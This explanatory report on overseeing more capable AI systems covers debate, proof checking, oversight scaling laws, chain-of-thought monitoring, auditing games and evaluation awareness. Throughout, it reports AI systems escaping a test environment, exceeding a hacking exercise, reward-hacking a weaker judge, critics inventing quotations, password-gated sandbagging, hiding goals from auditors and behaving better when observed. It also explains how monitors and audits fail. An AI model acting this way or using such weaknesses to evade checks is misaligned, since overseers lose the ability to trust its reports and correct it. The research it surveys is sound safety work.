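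The evidence supports the first explanation for how the agents got out and the second for why they stayed out so long. Overseers can't patch a flaw that nobody knows about, though stricter isolation would have left the agents fewer places to look for one. Noticing the agents did not take exceptional skill. Responders understood the essentials on 27 June. If they had stopped the test and not resumed it until they knew how the agents had got through, the attack two weeks later would probably not have happened.

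The agents also made oversight easier by discussing their plans on a message board and in their written reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well overseers would do against equally capable agents that were trying to hide.

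## Can a weaker overseer check the work of a stronger AI?

Some work is much easier to check than to produce. Finding two smaller numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while with pencil and paper, but once someone suggests 83 and 97, anyone can check them in under a minute. The checker doesn't need to know how that person found the numbers or whether that person is honest. An overseer of this kind of work can be far less skilled than the insider and still catch every mistake.

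Checking works best in mathematics, and most of what an insider does is harder to check. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger AI systems anyway.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code, and no paper explained it. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 working days to read it all. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)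 certified it as correct the next day.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that a person could in theory do this by hand, but there are too many steps. The kernel doesn't have to track why the author took a step, just as a chess arbiter who knows how the pieces move can confirm that a game was legal without being able to beat either player.

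*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

A bug in a checker could let a false proof through. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent told to prove something might look for a bug instead. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers advise running several checkers on the same proof, in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

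Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its reliability under Breitner's close supervision, so the same AI helped to find the Riemann proof and wrote one of the programs that checked it. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel checked the proof of con-leche's reliability, and other people wrote several of the other checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) adds that con-leche and con-ron rely on different compilers, which are very unlikely to share a bug. Wheeler relied on much the same reasoning when he used a second compiler to expose a corrupted one.

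The mathematicians also ran these checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. The checks did not require them to trust Claude or Alpöge, or to understand the proof. Mathematicians still have to work out what its new ideas are.

### What a proof checker cannot confirm

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted it. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

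In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that nobody had systematically tested what much of this code showed. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard writes that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have believed that a computer had checked the main result.

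The same gap appeared in December, when an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, but the accompanying papers claim there are infinitely many (GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026)). OpenAI also gave a second proof, without Lean code, based on methods that Kim Morrison had helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) wrote, at least half in jest, "So maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison, who knows those methods as well as almost anyone, still wanted a computer to check the result.

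Most of what insiders do has no formal statement to check. Suppose an AI agent rewrites a company's invoicing program. Someone could state precisely that each total must equal the sum of the items plus tax, and a computer could check a proof that it always does. A proof that the program never sends data outside the company would also be useful. But the company wants a program that does its job and nothing else that anyone would object to, and nobody can list every possible objection. The agent could prove that the program meets every requirement the company listed and still cause harm in a way nobody had thought to rule out.

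### Questioning a more powerful prover

Sometimes a weak overseer can check a claim by asking questions, without seeing a full proof. For example, suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. To test her claim, he shows her one ball in each hand, then puts them behind his back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He shows them again and asks whether he swapped them.

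If the balls really differ in colour, she answers correctly every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, however clever she is, and she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

(1/2)²⁰, or about 1 in a million.

After 20 correct answers the man can be nearly certain that the balls differ, though he still cannot see the difference himself.

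Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A weak verifier asks a powerful and possibly dishonest prover questions that the prover cannot predict. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

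The theorem applies to problems with an exact mathematical form, and the verifier has to know which questions will expose a liar. A person seldom knows that in an ordinary conversation with an AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares such a conversation to a consultancy, an experimental set-up in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. Many of the mistakes human judges made in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the evidence that mattered. Kerviel's exchanges with his bank's control staff were similar, since he was the only expert in the conversation and had something to hide.

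### A debate about one invoice

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each with an interest in exposing the other, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. The hope is that a judge who could not work out the answer alone can still tell which side has the better argument.

Suppose an AI system reports that 1,024 invoices come to £500,000. A second system says that the total is wrong. The judge has no time to add them up, so the debate goes like this:

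1. The first system splits the invoices into two halves and says that they come to £260,000 and £240,000. The judge checks that these figures add up to £500,000.
2. The second system says which half is wrong. It picks the second half.
3. The first system splits that half in two and gives a total for each part, the judge checks the sum, and the second system again picks the part it says is wrong.
4. After ten splits only invoice 731 is left. The first system says that it is for £9,400, and the second says £4,900. The judge looks at the invoice.

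The judge has done ten short sums and read one invoice. If the total was wrong, at least one of the two halves must have been wrong, so an honest critic could keep choosing a wrong half until only one invoice was left. If the total was right, the first system could give correct figures throughout, and the judge would see from the last invoice that the critic was wrong. The liar loses in both cases, even if it is much cleverer than the judge.

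Debate works this well only if the invoice is genuine, the judge can read it, and the two systems actually oppose each other. Two capable systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. The argument must also divide into parts so that an error in the whole shows up as an error in some part that the critic can find. A long chain of plausible reasoning about whether a merger will succeed, for example, may contain a flaw that neither side can locate. Theorists call this the problem of obfuscated arguments and have designed versions of debate to reduce it, but the guarantees of those versions depend on formal assumptions that everyday disputes may not meet.

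### The first experiments

In early tests of debate in 2022, people argued about passages that the judges could not read in full, and these short debates did not make the judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters that could read a passage hidden from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and the judges did even better when the researchers selected more persuasive debaters.

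Their result raised hopes for debate, but it concerned a gap in access more than a gap in skill, because the debaters could quote text that the judge had not seen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence for the judge and not from better checking. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges all the information in a range of tasks, the results were mixed.

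Burns and colleagues (2023) studied a different method, weak-to-strong training. They had a weak model label examples, mistakes included, and trained a stronger model on the labels. The strong model has already learned a great deal, so the hope is that the labels will show it which task to do and that it will then do the task better than its teacher. They showed that weak supervisors can draw out abilities in strong models this way. But this is a training method, and it does not establish whether a particular piece of the model's work is sound. A strong model could also learn to reproduce its teacher's regular mistakes, and the teacher would mark those answers as correct.

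### How quickly a larger gap defeats the overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change as the capability gap grows. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If an overseer's rating is *D* points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

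1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

An overseer rated equal to the AI has a 1/2 chance of winning. An overseer 400 points behind has a chance of 1/(1 + 10), so it wins about 1 contest in 11. At 800 points behind, it wins about 1 in 101.

The researchers had language models play four games in which one model acted as the overseer and another tried to defeat it. They rated each model in each role for every game, then compared these ratings with the model's general ability. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. From the trends, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points ahead of it in general ability.

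| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret enemy among them | Both sides improved, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
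| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Overseers improved, escapers did not | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7 per cent, but this is almost no better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time. In the other games, a player making random moves would hardly ever win, so a success rate of 10 per cent reflects some skill.

The 400 points in these estimates measure general ability, so the 1-in-11 rule doesn't apply to them directly. How much a general advantage matters depends on the game. Cleverer debaters were no better at persuading a judge, perhaps because each faced an equally clever opponent. In Wargames, extra ability did not help the escaping AI either, but the overseer still usually lost, so the game must have favoured the escaper from the start. An organisation would want a task that favours the overseer from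 the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the insider.

Backdoor Code is closest to what a real insider might do. The attacking model had to add a hidden flaw that passed the program's usual tests, produced a wrong output on an input the attacker chose, and did not make the overseer suspicious. Stronger models won more often because more of their flaws worked, though their working flaws were no better hidden than those from weaker models. Even the strongest attackers won only slightly more often than they lost against the weakest overseers, so the 10 per cent estimate seems to rest on extending the trend to larger gaps than the researchers tested. The flaws were also simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. An attacker who can spread a flaw over several files might do much better.

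Engels and colleagues also considered overseeing a much stronger model in stages. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game over an opponent of equal general ability, and loses one point of that advantage for every point by which the opponent is more able. Suppose also that the final model is 800 points more able than the first overseer.

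| Number of stages | Gap at each stage | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

The chance of success more than triples when the number of stages goes from one to four, but with eight there are too many opportunities to fail. Even the best plan fails two times in three. The estimates for the four real games already assume the best number of stages.

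The calculation assumes that the stages are independent and that each model that passes can be trusted to judge the next. If one disloyal model gets through, every later stage depends on a disloyal overseer. The experiments were also artificial, because the researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and Wargames was a story in which a third model decided whether the AI had escaped. The percentages are much more useful as evidence that results vary greatly between tasks than as forecasts for any real system.

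### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate in 2026. One model proposed a solution to a problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no secret evidence to reveal. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

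The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. The judges' scores, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In one of these pairs, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, could solve about 60 per cent of the logic puzzles alone, while the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, could solve only 29 per cent.

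The critic made no measurable difference with the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the proposer's work much less often once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's objection as evidence when they should have tested it. If a critic says that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can test that input. Merely noting that the critic disagrees tells the judge little, since a dishonest critic could have disagreed too.

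Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But their explanation suggests that, before relying on debate, an organisation could test whether the critic spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge actually checks what the critic says.

People may be better suited to judging debates than weak AI models are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 non-experts judged statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject in general.

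Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Hearing from a single advocate, who argued for either the true or the false statement, did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate result is encouraging, but guessing at random would have given 50 per cent, so more than half of the improvement only brought the judges up to chance. Even after debate, they chose the false statement about two times in five. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that increase was not statistically significant.

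Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent in one set of trials. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall could have been chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so there were fewer mistakes for debate to correct and more right answers that a persuasive argument for the wrong side could change.

### Training a model to persuade its judge

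In an experiment, a judge's mistakes only lower the judge's score. If developers use the same judge to train an AI system, the system can learn to exploit those mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. When a weaker model assigns the rewards, a wrong answer that convinces it earns as much reward as a correct one.

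Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers could use them to measure how well both models were doing.

The model became better at mathematics at first, but then its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. It had begun adding comments to its solutions that were written to look like the judge's. It did this about 90 per cent of the time when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost always by the time training was 60 per cent complete. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. An overseer who saw only the rewards would have thought the model was still improving.

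The researchers then added a critic, another copy of the model in training, which argued that the solution was wrong. If a share *r* of the judge's votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was *r* and the critic's was 1 − *r*. With the critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed a little under half the gap. Avoiding the later collapse matters more than this small improvement in the peak, because developers who don't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

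However, training did not make the critic honest. Some of its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but objecting earned more reward, so by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right. When the judge was too weak to check much, the critiques contained invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply largely made up for the weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but they tested models without further training. Kenton and colleagues also saw no advantage with their stronger judge.

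The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored longer ones. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it could stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the normal outcome of debate training unless developers take steps like this.

This seems right, since *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that AI judges are easy to exploit, even on school-level mathematics problems. A word limit fixes one known weakness, but a more capable model might find another that researchers haven't noticed.

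### Overseers that make the same mistakes

If people cannot read everything that AI systems produce, they can have other AI systems read it. How much this helps depends on whether those systems notice different things from the ones they check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right nine times in ten will agree most of the time even if they have nothing else in common. In the paper's experiments, AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

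As a result, oversight could get worse even as every model gets better. Suppose an AI programmer misses 20 per cent of the serious faults in its code, and an AI reviewer independently misses 20 per cent too, so 4 per cent get past both. Their successors each miss only 10 per cent, but they miss mostly the same faults, so 8 per cent now get past both, twice as many as before.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not help much, just as it doesn't with human reviewers who share a blind spot. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges and found that neither voting nor discussion made them significantly more accurate. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority who had the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The pattern reversed on panels of different models. Human judges benefited more from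 working as a group, and weighted voting raised their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Lean's checkers are less exposed to this problem because they apply exact rules, and a bug in one usually comes from how someone happened to write it. Language models learn from much the same text, often with similar methods, so they can make the same mistakes in many more ways. The recent debate experiments did little to reduce this overlap. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, and in Kenton and colleagues' work, the judge came from the same developer as the model it judged. Developers may well do the same in practice, using last year's model to check this year's. A competitor's model would probably be a better checker, but developers may be reluctant to show it their most sensitive work.

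### Work without an answer key

To find out whether a judge was right, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. The newest experiments therefore use mathematics problems, programs that a computer can test, and settled facts. Debate isn't really needed in these cases, because there is a better way to check the answers.

Methods that work in cases like the invoice debate may not work on a research plan or a legal strategy. The invoice debate had to end at a number on a piece of paper. A debate about whether to reorganise a hospital may end at a judgement on which informed people disagree, which gives a persuasive model more room to make a bad argument sound good. Kenton and colleagues call the move to such tasks the most critical open question, and Elasky and colleagues describe success on them as a hypothesis.

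An experiment known as sandwiching can partly answer this question. People use an AI system to answer questions in a field they don't know, and experts in that field then mark the answers. The non-experts stand in for future overseers. This can test oversight on medical or legal questions that no computer can mark. It works only while experts know better than the AI system, and in parts of mathematics they no longer do.

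A company could also test an AI overseer on the company's old code, using faults that took engineers months to find. If the overseer missed most of them, the company would know not to rely on it. If it found them all, the company would know that it could find the kind of fault that people eventually discover, but not how well it would do on faults that no engineer had ever noticed, because nobody could put those in the test.

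## Does being able to inspect and test an AI make up for its greater ability?

An AI company can put a thousand copies of a model in the same situation and count how many cheat. It can also read the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and examine the numbers inside the model as it works. No employer knows this much about an employee, so an overseer with this information might catch an insider who would otherwise be too clever to catch. The information does help, but researchers have mostly tested it on models no more capable than their auditors.

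### Many copies of one insider

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. AISI left internet access on, as it did for all its hacking tests at the time, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

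Someone who had watched only one of those runs would probably have seen nothing wrong. If a model misbehaves in a share *q* of runs, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

At the rate AISI observed, one run has about a 21 per cent chance of revealing the problem and ten runs have about a 90 per cent chance, but an employer can test a human insider this way only once.

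Repeating a test helps less when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of noticing, but if customers use it 10 million times, it will misbehave about 100 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes behaviour nearly as hard to find by testing. When the company monitored its own use of the model, it caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored. Anthropic also tests whether its models can deliberately take an action only very rarely, since a model with that ability could misbehave without being caught by ordinary tests.

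Overseers can also change one detail and run the test again. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57 per cent to 53 per cent.

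A bank could not have run both tests on Kerviel this way, because he would have remembered the first during the second. A model starts each run with no memory of the others, so the added line almost certainly caused the difference. But peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, called it very tentative, and reported the comparison for only one task.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

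OpenAI plans to monitor its models' chain of thought more widely after the Hugging Face attack, in which agents wrote openly about what they were doing. An overseer who reads such reasoning may learn of a plan before the model carries it out, while Snowden's supervisors had no comparable record of his thinking.

The reasoning is useful only if it reflects what drives the model's actions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two ways to measure this:

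- For faithfulness, a second model reads the first model's answer and reasoning, then predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different question. If the reasoning improves the predictions, it probably says something true about how the first model reaches its answers.
- For monitorability, researchers change something that alters the model's answer, such as adding a hint. A monitor that sees only the reasoning must then detect the influence.

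Models often don't say when they have used a hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed using a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who scored the faithfulness of 12 models with downloadable weights at between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

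These results are less damaging than they look. A model can take a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Breaking into a company takes many steps, and a model that has to keep track of them will probably write some of them down. An overseer will therefore probably learn more from a model's reasoning about a complicated attack than from its reasoning about a small lie.

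Developers do not yet measure the faithfulness of their models' written reasoning well enough for outsiders to compare models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, which check whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but does not cover it systematically in its safety reports. The paper also lists ways the written reasoning can mislead, such as when a model settles on an answer first and justifies it afterwards, or hides information in innocent-looking text.

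### Looking at the numbers inside

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at each stage of processing. Developers can record all of these numbers, but have difficulty knowing what they mean.

One method is a probe, a simple statistical test that researchers train on examples. They might record a model's activations while it gives honest and dishonest answers, and look for a pattern that separates the two. Another method is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into thousands of smaller patterns, or features, that people or other models try to label. More recent tools use a language model to describe the activations in ordinary sentences.

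Such methods have revealed things that an interview could not be relied on to reveal. In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. A court trying an employee has to infer such awareness from what the employee said and did.

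But the conclusion depends on someone having labelled the patterns correctly, and a tool that describes them in plain English can describe them falsely. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested such a tool on tasks like detecting that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up. They reduced the number of false claims the tool made. Training it for longer improved every result at first but could later make some of them worse, so a developer who kept training it might end up with a worse auditing tool.

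### Searching for a hidden aim

Researchers test whether such information is enough to expose a disloyal model by running an auditing game, in which they build such a model and ask others to investigate it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known one at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It went on to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of scoring well with reward models. Finally, they trained it not to admit this aim.

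Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and failed to discover it.

This is encouraging for overseers with full access, but the training data may have mattered as much as the model's internals. The data contained documents about the biases the model was exploiting, so a team that found those documents had most of the answer. A model that developed an unwanted aim by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

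Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable in *AuditBench* by replacing the human teams with an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each version of an older model, Llama 3.3, one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and passing off faked solutions to programming problems as real ones. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

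| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| An internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries and records from an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| A helper that chose the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gave the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |

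The three best methods drew text out of the model in ways that ordinary conversation does not allow, rather than looking inside it. A helper model generated many varied attempts. Without the helper, the same methods did no better than conversation, partly because the auditor seldom used them well.

The internal tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the same kind of model with the stronger training, the tools made the auditor slightly worse. The hardest models had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had the stronger training. The auditor's success rate on these averaged 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

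Sheshadri and colleagues examined why good evidence did not always lead to the right answer. For one of the models that faked solutions, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming contests, a strong clue. But the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The adjustment for honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, similarly reports that current tools for reading activations give AI auditors no clear gains.

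### Models that hide what they can do

A developer may decide which safeguards a model needs by testing how dangerous it could be. A model that deliberately does badly on such a test is sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two of them performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, that might confuse an auditor. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

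After a combined 160 hours of work, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. A deception probe correctly flagged a sandbagger, but it also flagged harmless models because of their odd behavior, and the auditors could not tell when its results were right.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, but they found that training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. Some of the harmless models improved too, so the auditors could not easily use this to identify the sandbaggers.

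A developer may not need to identify which models are sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To find out how dangerous a model could be, it can train every model on a few correct answers and measure what each can do afterwards. An employer can't make a worker feigning incompetence reveal their real ability by showing them one worked example. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to restore in models trained to underperform unless given a password than in models that have their own reasons for sandbagging. The method also requires the developer to know a correct answer, which is a problem if the model is more capable than every expert.

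All these games are limited as evidence because researchers implanted the behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool that finds implanted behaviour is equally good at finding behaviour that arises naturally.

With a real model, auditors also don't know whether there is anything to find. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to do parts of the work. Anthropic found no sandbagging or long-term deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. The AI auditor, using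 conversation alone, found hidden aims in about a third of the models known to have them, so a clean result from an audit with that success rate is only mildly reassuring.

### When the model knows it is a test

The guards at Y-12 did well in their test because their employer had warned them. An AI model may be able to detect a test without being warned, an ability called evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell which of 746 records of AI systems at work came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Given one random record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families compared.

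Some models do more than notice that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that when Opus 4.6 was tested on finding obscure facts on the web, it in some cases recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named two testing organisations, Apollo and METR, in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

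Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. A model may not consider the question unprompted, and may not change its behaviour if it does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It cites another that found that recognising a test and acting on that knowledge are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

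In Anthropic's latest models, though, knowing about the test does seem to affect behaviour. During its audits, the company has an AI investigator read a model's activations and judge whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the investigator judged that it had in 43 per cent of audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed. That is a serious omission, since the choice could have been anything from pointing out that the scenario looked artificial to hiding misconduct. Overseers should worry about models that behave better when observed, and the comparison by peralice suggests that at least some of the change is of this kind.

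A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use if it believes that its actions have no consequences. In several hacking tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Claude's conduct in those tests may therefore be poor evidence of what it would do if it knew the systems were real. Anthropic gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

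One outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on whether a model was aligned, because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Looking inside the model may help with this problem. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. This shows that such behaviour can be undone, but they had trained it in themselves and so knew exactly what to undo.

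### Do the advantages last as models improve?

A developer can copy a model however capable it is, but each test of a more capable model is probably less informative. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites research showing that models' awareness of being tested grows with their size. Simple remedies have not stopped this awareness from growing during training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes removing every example that mentioned being tested from one stage of a small training run, but awareness still rose. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but models also get better at spotting small flaws in them.

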